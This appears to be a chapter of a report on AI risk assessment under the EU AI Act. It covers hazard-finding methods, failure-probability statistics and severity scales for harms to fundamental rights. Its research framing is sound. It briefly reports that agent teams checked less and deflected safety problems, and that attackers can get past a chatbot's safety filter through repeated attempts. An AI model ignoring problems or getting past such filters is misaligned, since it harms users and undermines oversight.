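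The hazards a provider finds depend largely on which characteristics of the system it considers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) reports that the January 2026 working draft required providers to consider how autonomous a system is and how far its behaviour adapts during use. Both matter for AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out in many steps with tools such as email or a web browser. The paper recommends an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems connected to it and the people it affects. Providers can use this inventory to rule out hazards as well as identify them. For example, an agent that can only draft rejection letters creates fewer hazards than one that can also send them.

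A list of technical characteristics helps less in finding hazards to fundamental rights, because engineers may not know how a decision affects the people subject to it. The 2025 quality management draft suggests ways to check this part of the work, which include consulting people who might be affected or civil society groups that represent them, a team of independent experts from several fields, and the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights. For example, a parents' association could probably have warned the provider about employment gaps before anyone ran a test.

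### Three methods of searching

Safety engineers have several systematic ways to find hazards. Touzet and colleagues describe the main ones and how to adapt them to advanced AI. Applying three of them to the scan-reading software shows how they differ.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst asks how each component or function of a system could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. For example, the analyst might record that an image classifier misses tumours under five millimetres because its training data contained few of them, and that the software then clears the scan. The method is thorough when a system's parts have separate jobs. A neural network has few such parts, so the analyst usually treats the whole model as one component and has to identify its failure modes without help from its structure.

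A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, tracing an unwanted event, such as an undiagnosed cancer, back to its causes through AND and OR gates. Here the cancer goes undiagnosed if the software AND the radiologist both miss the tumour. Analysts use the tree to find the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the event. But it is easy to treat the branches of an AND gate as independent. If the software misses one tumour in 50 and a radiologist working alone misses one in 10, multiplying the two rates gives a combined miss rate of one in 500. A radiologist who trusts the software may look less closely at scans it has cleared. If the radiologist then misses half of the tumours that the software missed, the true rate is one in 100.

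System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats people and machines together as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller acts on something and receives feedback. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which create danger if the controller takes them, omits them or takes them at the wrong time. If the hospital's managers raise the number of scans per hour because the software is fast, but news of missed tumours takes a year to reach them, the loop is unsafe even though nothing has broken. In an AI example from Touzet and colleagues, an automated policy filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory protocol, and the human override comes too late.

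There is little evidence on how well these methods work for machine learning. In 2023 Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners for *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* about how they managed social and ethical risks, and asked for their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The study found that both methods could give risk assessment a suitable structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. Rismani and colleagues also applied both methods to image generators in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), at three stages: preparing data, combining the model with other models, and use. They found a broad range of technical, social and ethical hazards, many of them in the interactions between models, users and development teams. In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for controlling an AI agent, and concluded that STPA can find causes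 of hazards that an unstructured analysis may miss.

These studies show that the methods can identify plausible hazards for AI. They can't show how many hazards the methods miss, because none of them compared the resulting list with harms that later occurred. The interviews recorded opinions about the methods, and the other two studies were exercises by the researchers themselves. An analyst therefore has to choose between the methods based on their logic, by which STPA is better suited to hazards that arise from interactions between the parts of a system and FMEA to those that arise within a single part.

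### Harm without a malfunction

Engineers use FMEA to look for failures, but AI systems often cause harm without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases in road vehicles. It requires engineers to look for design limitations, such as a network's tendency to confuse shadows with obstacles, and for the conditions that trigger them, such as a low sun. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying on an assistance system and no longer watching the road.

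The standard sorts driving scenarios in two ways, by whether the engineers know of them and by whether the car handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car meets a shadow at midday and drives on | The car meets a long shadow at sunset and brakes |
| Unknown | An untested mix of road and weather that the car would handle | An untested mix in which the car would brake for no reason |

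Engineers reduce the known unsafe scenarios by improving the design or by restricting where and when the system operates. They search for unknown ones, for instance by driving long distances on varied roads and by simulating random combinations of light, weather and traffic. Once they find an unsafe scenario, they can deal with it. They never find them all, so the manufacturer has to argue that what remains is small enough.

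This scheme is useful for AI in other sectors because it makes the unknown an explicit part of the assessment. It transfers best to systems with a bounded setting, where engineers can systematically vary conditions such as light, weather and road type for driving, or scanner type and patient age for medical imaging. Engineers have no comparable list of conditions to vary for a conversation, and barely one for an agent that can use any website.

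AI systems working together can also cause harm without a malfunction. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied cooperative teams of agents that had each been safety-trained individually. On software and consulting tasks, the teams could act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

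An analyst using FMEA with one row per agent could easily miss this hazard, because the same agent may check carefully when it works alone. An analyst using STPA is more likely to find it, because they have to name the controller responsible for each check and would notice that there is none. The results of the remedies are consistent with the hazard arising because no agent is responsible. Group chats and mutual critique, which give the agents more feedback but put none of them in charge, did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Now that the result is public, a provider that sells teams of agents will find it hard to claim the hazard was unforeseeable.

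### Hazards that are not on the list

Before the study, a provider could have followed every step of prEN 18228 and still have left diffusion of responsibility off its list. This suggests a general argument against risk assessment for AI:

1. An assessment can rate only the hazards on its list.
2. Nobody can list some hazards of general-purpose AI in advance.
3. The assessment therefore understates the risk.

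The claim that an assessment can rate only listed hazards is true of the Safety Gate method, in which every risk level belongs to a written scenario. It isn't true of every method. ISO 21448 has a place for scenarios that nobody has identified, and statisticians can estimate how often new ones will appear. I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next observation is of a kind not seen before is roughly

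n₁ / N

where N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose testers hold 2,000 conversations with a chatbot, and 12 kinds of failure each turn up in a single conversation. The estimate is 12/2,000, so about 0.6% of further conversations would show a failure that isn't on the list. The provider can put that figure into the assessment without knowing what the failures are. It can't rate their severity, however, which is half of the risk.

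A provider can list hazards in advance if the list doesn't have to be too specific. No one can write down every harmful conversation, but a provider can list the harms, such as burns, self-harm or a stolen identity, and work backwards from each with a fault tree. An inventory of an agent's actions narrows the list further. Even so, some gaps probably remain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that it is currently unclear which hazardous events developers of the most advanced AI should identify. Existing approaches concentrate on dangerous capabilities, although engineers also recognise misspecified goals as a hazard, where developers train a system towards something other than what they wanted. The failure in the agent teams was a new route to harm, which a provider could have overlooked even if it had listed the harm itself.

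The conclusion holds only if the missing hazards would change the result. Under Safety Gate rules, where the worst scenario sets the overall risk, an omission matters only if the missing scenario would have rated higher than all the others. A toy that already poses a serious risk can't rate any higher, but a chatbot with ten low-risk scenarios on its list can be badly underrated if an eleventh, which nobody thought of, is fatal. The draft European standard also requires an evaluation of the overall residual risk, and if the provider adds the risks up, every omission makes the total too low. Cautious estimates for the listed hazards may offset this, but only by luck. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that an incomplete list tends to make the risk look too low, and the error is largest for systems whose listed risks are low.

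Exploratory testing is one way to find hazards that nobody foresaw. Testers try to provoke failures without a fixed script, as the PIRG researchers did with the talking toys, and add what they find to the list. The results also provide the numbers for Good's estimate. But the estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use, and testers who deliberately look for failures don't behave like ordinary users. Short tests can miss failures, as they would have with the toys, whose filters weakened as conversations went on. Testers must also recognise a failure, which is easy for instructions on lighting a match and hard for a slight bias in a ranking. Even if testing reduced the share of conversations with new failures to 0.06%, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would still produce about 600 of them daily.

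Monitoring after release answers some of these objections because it observes real users. Article 9(2)(c) requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from this monitoring, so the list of hazards is supposed to grow while the system is in use. The draft logging standard requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including those that can help identify dangerous situations. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough to identify it and trace its cause. With these logs, a hospital could discover in the second year that missed tumours cluster among patients scanned on the new machine.

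By then, some patients have already received late treatment. Monitoring finds hazards through the people they harm, which is tolerable when the harm is small or reversible but much less so when a single case could be catastrophic. It also depends on someone noticing the harm. A burned child is taken to hospital, but an applicant whom the software ranked sixty-third sees only a rejection and has nothing to report. To find that hazard after release, the provider has to compare the logged rankings of returning parents and other applicants, which it will do only if someone has already thought to ask whether they differ.

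## Estimating the probability of harm from an AI system

After listing its system's hazards, a provider has to estimate how likely each one is to harm someone. The Safety Gate method defines this probability for a hammer as the chance that one hammer injures its user during its lifetime. The AI Act defines risk by the probability that harm occurs, but doesn't specify whether that means harm in a single use, to one person over several years, or to anybody at all.

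### The probability of what event?

Gasiola and colleagues compare estimating the probability of harm from an AI system to forecasting rain. A 40% chance of rain can mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past. It can also mean that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, so it is almost certain to rain at some point. Likewise, a single interaction with an AI system seldom causes harm, but the chance that at least one interaction does within a year can be high because the risk accumulates across people and over time.

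Suppose a chatbot causes harm in one of every 10 million conversations and has 50 million conversations a day. It then causes five harms a day on average. If p is the probability per conversation, n is the number of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one harm on a given day is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^50,000,000 ≈ 99.3%

The table shows how the choice of event would change the chatbot's rating in the Safety Gate table if the harm were a death.

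| Event | Probability | Risk level at severity 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation causes the harm | 1 in 10 million | Low |
| A person who has ten conversations a day suffers the harm within five years | About 1 in 550 | Serious |
| Somebody suffers the harm on a given day | 99.3% | Serious |

The probability that a chatbot harms one person over five years is the closest to what an assessor would calculate for a hammer. The Safety Gate method sets a hammer's risk level without considering how many are sold, but a chatbot that runs on its provider's servers has no separate copies, so the assessor has to decide what counts as the product. Almost any popular chatbot will pose a serious risk if the product is the whole service, because it will eventually harm someone, but hardly any will pose a serious risk if the product is one conversation. Calculating the probability per person keeps chatbots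 comparable with other products, and the provider can report the number of users separately.

A probability of harm per person can mislead if it is an average across users. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations on average, but affects only one user in a thousand, such as people in a mental health crisis. If these users have as many conversations as everyone else, their risk is 1 in 10,000 per conversation. At ten conversations a day, each of them has an 84% chance of suffering the harm at least once within five years.

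The 99.3% figure also depends on the conversations being independent. If a faulty update caused all of a year's 1,825 harms on one day, the average would still be five a day, but the chance of harm on a randomly chosen day would be only 1 in 365. Many products built on the same model can likewise fail at the same time.

Some harms build up gradually, so that no single event causes them. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. An assessor who asks whether one post causes harm will estimate a probability near zero for every post, and adding up those estimates will not reveal the harm. The assessor has to estimate the probability of a cumulative outcome, such as "a user's mental health declines over a year of use".

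### What a clean test shows

Providers need an estimate before release, when the only evidence may be a test in which nothing went wrong. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3/n

After 100,000 test conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. This is 300 times the rate of 1 in 10 million in the chatbot example, and at 50 million conversations a day it would allow up to 1,500 failures daily. To lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, the provider would need 30 million test conversations without a failure, about as many conversations as its users have in 14 hours. With one failure, it would need about 47 million.

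The 95% confidence level means that a system whose failure rate is exactly at the bound would complete the test without a failure one time in 20. If 20 providers each tested such a system, on average one would see no failures. A provider that repeats a failed test until it sees no failures has shown very little about its system's failure rate.

Testers see what the chatbot writes but not what the user does afterwards, so the bound applies to dangerous answers. In the notation of ISO 14971, it limits P₁, the probability of a hazardous situation. P₂ is the probability that such a situation leads to harm. If P₂ is 1 in 300, 100,000 clean conversations are enough to bound the probability of harm at 1 in 10 million, but the provider needs evidence for the 1 in 300. Separating P₁ from P₂ doesn't help when the output is itself the harm. If recruitment software marks an applicant down for a gap in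 employment, the unequal treatment has already happened.

### Test miles for self-driving cars

The best-known version of this argument is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety with 95% confidence, using human drivers in the United States in 2013 as the comparison.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
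|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

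The 275 million miles follow from the same 3/n formula. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. They also found that the evidence becomes harder to collect as the cars improve, because failures become rarer.

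The choice of event also matters, since a crash rate takes far fewer miles to establish than a death rate. Deaths can be inferred from crashes if crashes are fatal as often as they are with human drivers, but a self-driving car might avoid most minor collisions and still make a rare fatal mistake that no human would make.

Peter Bishop, commenting on the RAND figures on a mailing list for safety engineers, noted that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each in a year would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the cars must encounter the same conditions as human drivers, and as often, since a million miles on dry suburban roads would provide little evidence about driving in snow.

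Regulators now combine several kinds of evidence. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles call for an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, checks on any simulations used, and reports from vehicles in service. In 2021 the US road safety regulator began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Much of the mileage has come from commercial service, so the public has been exposed to the risk while companies were still measuring it. The robotaxi company Waymo passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025, which is enough to learn a good deal about crashes and injuries but less than the minimum needed to estimate the rate of deaths.

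### An event nobody has observed yet

When no harm occurs during testing, it is unclear which probability of harm the provider should report. Gasiola and colleagues note that a frequentist, who equates probability with how often something happens, may assign zero probability to an event that never occurred in the data. Most frequentist statisticians would also report the 95% upper confidence bound, which is about 3/n, where n is the number of independent trials.

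A Bayesian treats probability as a degree of belief, starting with a prior, a judgement of how plausible each possible failure rate is, and updating it with the test results. If every rate from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible beforehand, the estimated failure rate after n trials without a failure is 1/(n + 2), which is never zero. The prior can also draw on earlier evidence. For instance, a provider might count 10 million failure-free conversations with its previous model as if the new model had produced them.

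| Estimate of the failure rate | After 100 clean conversations | After 100,000 clean conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Frequentist 95% upper bound | About 3 in 100 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Bayesian estimate, all rates equally plausible beforehand | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Bayesian estimate, counting 10 million conversations with the previous model | About 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10 million |

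The same 100 conversations can therefore support a report of zero risk or of a 3% failure rate. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation suits the provider. They point out that providers who report observed frequencies have a reason to collect little data. If a chatbot fails once in every 1,000 conversations, a test of 100 has a 90% chance of finding no failures, so the provider will probably report a rate of zero. A more careful provider of the same chatbot who tests 10,000 will find about ten failures and report a rate of about 1 in 1,000.

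Requiring the upper confidence bound reverses this incentive. The provider that found no failures in 100 conversations would have to report 3 in 100, while the provider that found ten failures in 10,000 would report about 17 in 10,000. But the bound depends on the size of the test as well as the danger of the product, and Gasiola and colleagues observe that small and medium-sized companies would find it especially hard to pay for extensive tests and for the analysis of user logs. To spare these companies, a regulator could accept the lower confidence bound instead, but that bound is zero after any test that finds no failures.

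Bayesian estimates avoid an estimate of zero but can be manipulated through the prior. With the optimistic prior in the table, a thousandfold increase in testing barely changes the result. A prior based on experience is still reasonable, and is often the only way to use what people already know. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device manufacturers, recommends using comparable earlier products and regulators' defect databases as reference points. A regulator can ask where a prior came from and whether the new product is similar enough to earlier ones to justify it.

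Gasiola and colleagues advise requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, since none suits every case. For unobserved harms, the upper bound seems the best starting figure, because an honest provider can lower it only by testing more. Reporting the number of trials next to each estimate would take little effort and would let readers see when an estimate of zero is based on only 100 conversations. Neither measure helps with an event that nobody can test repeatedly, such as the use of an AI system to build a biological weapon.

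### Different users

Like Good's estimate of unseen failures, all these formulas hold only if the tests resemble real use. If the tests don't, more trials narrow the estimate's margin of error but don't correct its bias.

Suppose software for reading scans misses 1% of tumours in images from one type of scanner and 5% in images from another. In a trial where 90% of the tumours come from the first type, the software misses 1.4% overall. In a hospital with the opposite mix, the same software misses 4.6%. If the manufacturer reports the two rates separately, each hospital can work out its own overall rate, unless it uses a type of scanner that was missing from the trial.

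Machine learning makes this problem worse in two ways. First, a model can overfit, which means it fits its training data too closely. ISO's *Medical devices*, a 2025 draft of guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, warns that overfitted models perform worst when new data don't match the training data. Second, a model can learn common cases at the expense of rare ones. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) explains that further training on common cases can steer a model away from rare but real behaviour, so that it overlooks extreme and critical conditions. A random test sample will also contain few of those conditions, so the test may miss the model's failures on them.

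The probability of harm is even harder to estimate for chatbots, because nobody can list all the conditions in which they will be used. Touzet and colleagues doubt that observing a model in the laboratory can show for certain how it will behave in other environments or with other users. The final version of the medical guidance, which ISO (2026) published in June, does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI.

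### Model updates

A test result applies to the version that was tested. If a hospital's software reads 1,000 scans a month and goes two years without a particular failure, the upper bound on that failure's rate is 1 in 8,000 scans. But if the manufacturer replaces the model every month and can't show that the old results still hold, the bound never falls below 3 in 1,000. ISO/IEC describe how continuous improvement undermines earlier verification by gradually moving the system away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

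Updates can also make ordinary software less safe. IEC's standard *Medical device software* (2015), better known as IEC 62304, treats maintenance as equal in importance to development because many incidents involve servicing or maintenance, including unsuitable updates. But a programmer who corrects one function can often show that the rest of the program is unaffected, whereas retraining a neural network can change its answers to questions unrelated to the reason for the update.

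The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, can approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer may then make those changes without a new application. The FDA can require that each change meet performance requirements and that the manufacturer give notice if the device doesn't work as intended. In effect, the manufacturer agrees in advance on how it will renew the evidence. This suits a company that controls its own model and retrains it on a schedule, but it would do little for the maker of a talking toy whose supplier replaces the language model without warning.

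### Adversaries who adapt

Random testing is least informative about failures that people cause deliberately. Suppose one request in 10 million gets past a chatbot's safety filter. Ordinary users will rarely write that request by accident, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly, as can anyone who reads about it online. For these users, the probability of failure is close to 1 until the provider blocks the request.

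Even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can succeed by trying many times. If each attempt works with probability 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts is 95%, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n calculation. Real attackers learn from each refusal and need fewer attempts, so it is more useful to measure how much time, money and skill a competent team needs to defeat the safeguards. The provider must then estimate how many people have those resources and a reason to use them. That number depends on conditions outside the laboratory and can change after release.

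People can adapt to an AI system without malicious intent. As job applicants learn which phrases a ranking program scores highly, its measured accuracy will decline even though nobody has changed the software.

### Assuming that the software will fail

One convention for medical device software avoids estimating the probability of failure by assuming that failure is certain. Under the 2006 edition of IEC 62304, manufacturers had to assume a 100% probability of software failure if that failure could create a hazard. According to the Johner Institute, the 2015 amendment kept this assumption only for sorting software into safety classes, and manufacturers may use more realistic figures when they estimate risk. In its 2023 guidance, the FDA still advises that it may sometimes be prudent to assume a 100% probability in a risk assessment, because unrealistically low estimates can lead manufacturers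 to choose the wrong protective measures.

The convention is based on the difference between random and systematic failures. Metal parts fail randomly as they wear out, and engineers can measure how long such parts usually last. Software failures are systematic, because a fault produces the same failure every time the triggering input arrives until someone changes the design. Older FDA guidance therefore concluded that traditional statistical methods can't determine the probability of software failures and that manufacturers should concentrate on severity.

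The manufacturer still rates the rest of the chain. For the scan-reading software, the assessor assumes that the software misses the tumour. If the radiologist then misses it half the time, and the delay worsens the outcome for one patient in ten, the probability of harm to a patient with a tumour is:

1 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20

A second reader who catches nine in ten of the tumours that the others missed would reduce this to 1/200. The convention directs attention to safeguards outside the software. It also suits AI because a provider can't lower the result by running a small test, and an update or a new attack can't make the assumption too optimistic.

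Assuming that the software will fail means the assessment ignores how well it works. A neural network's mistakes are often part of its normal performance, and trials can measure them. If a missed tumour has a 1/20 chance of harming the patient and the software misses one tumour in 50, the probability of harm to a patient with a tumour is 1/1,000, but the convention puts it at 1/20. A rival product that misses one in five would get the same rating. The 2006 rule was written for software that departs from its specification, whereas ISO/IEC list the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verifying AI.

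The Johner Institute objects that the assumption makes almost any standalone program look unacceptable, such as one that recommends medication without a hardware safeguard. It proposes estimating the probability's order of magnitude instead, which is often enough because each probability band in a medical risk table usually spans a factor of 100. For new software that follows the standards and whose tests run nearly all of the relevant code, it considers a probability of at most 1 in 100 per use case defensible. This reasoning transfers poorly to neural networks. Processing a single scan may run nearly every line of the program, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, so a test on one scan reveals little about how the network will behave on the next.

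For a chatbot, the assessor must also decide which failure to assume, because the possible outputs are almost unlimited. The convention of assuming failure works once the failure is specific. In the illustrative calculation for the talking toy, raising the chance that the toy answers a question about matches from 1/2 to 1 doubles the probability of severe burns to 1/10,000. This is still a high risk in the Safety Gate table, so the provider can concentrate on finding out how often children ask about matches.

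Assessors can therefore reasonably use measured rates for frequent errors under familiar conditions, and assume failure where errors are too rare to measure or where someone may provoke them deliberately. But assuming failure is informative only if something can still prevent the harm after the software fails. For example, if an AI agent rejects job applicants and sends the letters without human review, assuming that it discriminates makes the probability of harm 1, however carefully the provider built it.

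## Rating severity when the harm is not an injury

When recruitment software rejects a qualified 58-year-old because of age, the applicant needs no medical care. The Safety Gate scale is based on medical treatment and recovery, so an assessor using it would choose level 1 or find no harm. The AI Act requires providers to assess risks to equality, privacy and the right to a fair trial, but gives them no scale for doing so.

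Harm to mental health is an intermediate case, because doctors can diagnose it. The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation, adopted in November 2025 and applicable from 2030, extends the duty to protect children's health to their mental health and cognitive development. Such harm is awkward to rate on the Safety Gate scale, because the criteria for duration and treatment can conflict. A talking toy might make a child so anxious that the child needs weekly therapy for eight months. Effects that last longer than six months point to level 3, but level 3 normally involves a hospital stay, which this child never needs. The two criteria seldom conflict for a broken bone, since a worse fracture needs more treatment and takes longer to heal.

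Reversibility is the part of the scale that transfers best to other harms, and the main methods for rating harm to fundamental rights also use it.

### Why these harms are hard to measure

Gasiola and colleagues give three reasons: the harms are often intangible, people perceive them differently, and their effects are hard to trace.

When a company exposes someone's personal data, the harm may be lost control over their life, fear of what others will do with the data, or things they no longer dare to do. None of this leaves visible evidence. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) argues that only economics and medicine have effective measures of harm, and that relying on them makes every other violation look insignificant. An assessor using only those measures would count a data leak that leads to fraud but overlook one that only exposes people's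 secrets. In data protection cases, however, the EU's Court of Justice has accepted fear of misuse as damage, without requiring a minimum level of seriousness, and held in 2024 that physical injury is not by nature more serious than non-material damage.

Perception matters because the same act can distress one person and leave another indifferent. In a case against the Austrian postal service, a man learned that the company had classed him as sympathetic to a political party. He said he felt very upset and exposed, but the courts found no harm beyond these temporary feelings. The European Court of Human Rights considers both what is objectively at stake and how the applicant perceives it.

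People can also overestimate or underestimate a harm. Malgieri and Santos cite two examples from the Danish Institute for Human Rights. Social media users may believe that a platform is suppressing their posts when the posts are simply unpopular. Other users may feel safe because a platform promises to anonymise their data, even though flaws in the anonymisation let outsiders identify them. An assessor who relied only on complaints would rate the first harm too high and miss the second.

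Tracing effects is hardest when the harm passes through other people's decisions. Suppose a judge reads an AI summary that leaves out part of the defendant's argument. To rate the consequences, an assessor would need to know how the judge would have ruled after reading the full argument. When the harm is to democracy, the assessor may have to trace effects across a whole electorate. If a chatbot gives the wrong closing time for polling stations, some people will miss the vote, but nobody can identify them all or tell whether their votes would have changed the result.

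### Putting a price on a right

Even an assessor who could observe every effect would need a unit for comparing them, usually money. Gasiola and colleagues consider measurement in money feasible for the right to property and the freedom to conduct a business, but unsuited to freedom of expression or the rule of law. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission concluded that the impact on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

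Courts nevertheless put a monetary value on violated rights when they award damages. In *Bindl v Commission* (2025), a German citizen had used a Facebook account to sign in on a Commission website, which led to the unlawful transfer of his IP address to the United States. The EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay him €400 for the resulting uncertainty about what would happen to the data. Because this was the amount he had claimed, the judgment gives little indication of how a court would calculate damages for such a harm.

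Assessors also can't safely multiply such awards by the number of people affected. At €400 each, 10,000 people whose data a company unlawfully sends abroad would suffer €4 million of harm. A government that valued preventing one death at €4 million would then have to rate those transfers as severely as a death. The court set the award to compensate one person for one violation, and it had no reason to consider how the amount would compare with the value of a life.

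### Whether rights belong in a risk assessment

Some legal scholars object to more than the choice of unit. Malgieri and Santos discuss several of them, including Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who describe fundamental rights as moral boundaries, and Mireille Hildebrandt, who stresses that a violation requires no proof of harm. Their points can be combined into one argument:

1. A fundamental right is a moral boundary that protects a person's dignity, unlike an asset that can lose part of its value.
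2. Conduct therefore either respects the right or violates it, whether or not anyone suffers measurable harm.
3. A risk assessment needs harms that come in degrees, and it allows a low probability to compensate for a severe harm.
4. A boundary that people may cross whenever the probability is low enough no longer works as a boundary.
5. Risk assessment is therefore the wrong way to protect fundamental rights.

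Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, call the Act a medley of product safety and fundamental rights law and warn that it may protect neither safety nor rights well enough.

Malgieri and Santos reply to the second premise by distinguishing violations, which either occur or don't, from interferences, which range from trivial to grave. Staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes slightly with that person's private life. Filming them in the crowd is worse, filming them in their living room through an open window is worse still, and filming them in the toilet is among the most intense interferences. A court will find a violation once the interference is grave enough.

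Judges already grade interferences in this way. In *Tele2 Sverige*, a case about laws requiring the retention of phone and internet users' traffic and location data, the Court of Justice found the interference so serious that only the fight against serious crime could justify it. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it referred to "measuring the seriousness of the interference". Even Yeung and Bygrave accept differences of degree, and one of their examples contrasts reading one private letter with reading five years of someone's diaries.

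The court rulings are a good answer to the claim that rights have no degrees, but they don't answer the fourth premise. The judges weighed the seriousness of an interference against the importance of its aim. They did not have to discount the interference for being unlikely, because it is certain under a law that requires companies to retain everyone's data.

A better answer to the fourth premise is that every institution has some chance of violating rights. Human judges sometimes deny people a fair hearing, and human recruiters sometimes discriminate. If no chance were low enough to accept, courts and employers could not operate. The premise is more convincing for rights that allow no exceptions, such as the prohibitions of torture and slavery. Gasiola and colleagues similarly argue that harm to the recognised core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose, and they read the AI Act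 as putting severity before probability.

Yeung and Bygrave use probability differently. As Malgieri and Santos interpret them, the risk to a right is the uncertainty about whether a new practice violates it. This suits legal departments, since lawyers often have to predict how a court will rule. But Malgieri and Santos object that it gives assessors little guidance except to compare the practice with clear violations.

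### Scales without units

Most working methods rate harms on an ordinal scale, where "high" is worse than "medium" but not by any fixed amount. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that these rankings can draw on decisions by courts and legislatures, such as rulings that one right outweighs another, or the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. However, a ruling depends on the facts of its case, so data protection may outweigh a company's commercial interests in one judgment and not in the next.

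Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, rates severity by gravity and effort. Gravity covers the intensity, consequences and duration of the violation, and effort is what it takes to overcome the harm and reverse its effects. Experts estimate a range for each from their knowledge of case law and the literature. Malgieri and Santos think that such terms need clearer criteria, and propose a longer list of parameters in three groups: how serious the breach of law is, how society and the people affected perceive it, and how it changes people's lives. Assessors rate each parameter low, medium or high, then judge the case as a whole.

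The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has published a voluntary method for governments and companies. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides severity into scale, scope and reversibility. Assessors first analyse the system's context and may consult the people it could affect. They then assess each impact in detail and plan how to reduce it. They also ask which groups would suffer a given harm more acutely than others. MediaLaws' *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* describes another method, FRIAct, which produces numerical scores.

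| Method | What the assessor rates | How the ratings are combined |
|---|---|---|
| Mantelero | Gravity and effort | Expert judgement, giving a range |
| Malgieri and Santos | Breach of law, perceptions and effects on people's lives | Human judgement of the whole case, without a formula |
| HUDERIA | Scale, scope and reversibility, with probability rated separately | Users choose their own rule |
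| FRIAct | Severity and probability for each right in the EU Charter | A numerical score for each right |

In HUDERIA, "scale" means the seriousness of the harm, whereas Malgieri and Santos use it for the number of people affected. HUDERIA includes that number in "scope", along with the people's vulnerability and the period over which the effects occur.

The AI Act also has its own procedure, the fundamental rights impact assessment. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) analyses the duty in Article 27 as adopted in 2024. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out the assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Banks and insurers must do the same if they use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must all describe how, how often and for how long they will use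 the system, whom it is likely to affect, what specific harms it could cause, and what they will do if harm occurs. A town council that buys recruitment software therefore has to carry out the assessment, while a private employer using the same software usually doesn't.

Article 27 lists the contents of the assessment without prescribing a severity scale. Several organisations have tried to fill the gap:

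- Mantelero led the development of a model for the Catalan data protection authority. According to the Catalan Data Protection Authority's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have adopted it.
- ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* takes deployers, especially public authorities, through five phases.
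- ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, has asked for assessment methods and benchmarks grounded in human rights standards, and for assessors with expertise in those rights.

### How far assessors agree

The Catalan project tested its model on real cases in education, worker management, healthcare and welfare. The Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025) reports that people with a suitable background could complete a first round of assessment with limited effort. This is the developers' own evaluation of how much work the method takes. To find out how reliable the ratings are, the developers would have to compare several teams' ratings of the same system.

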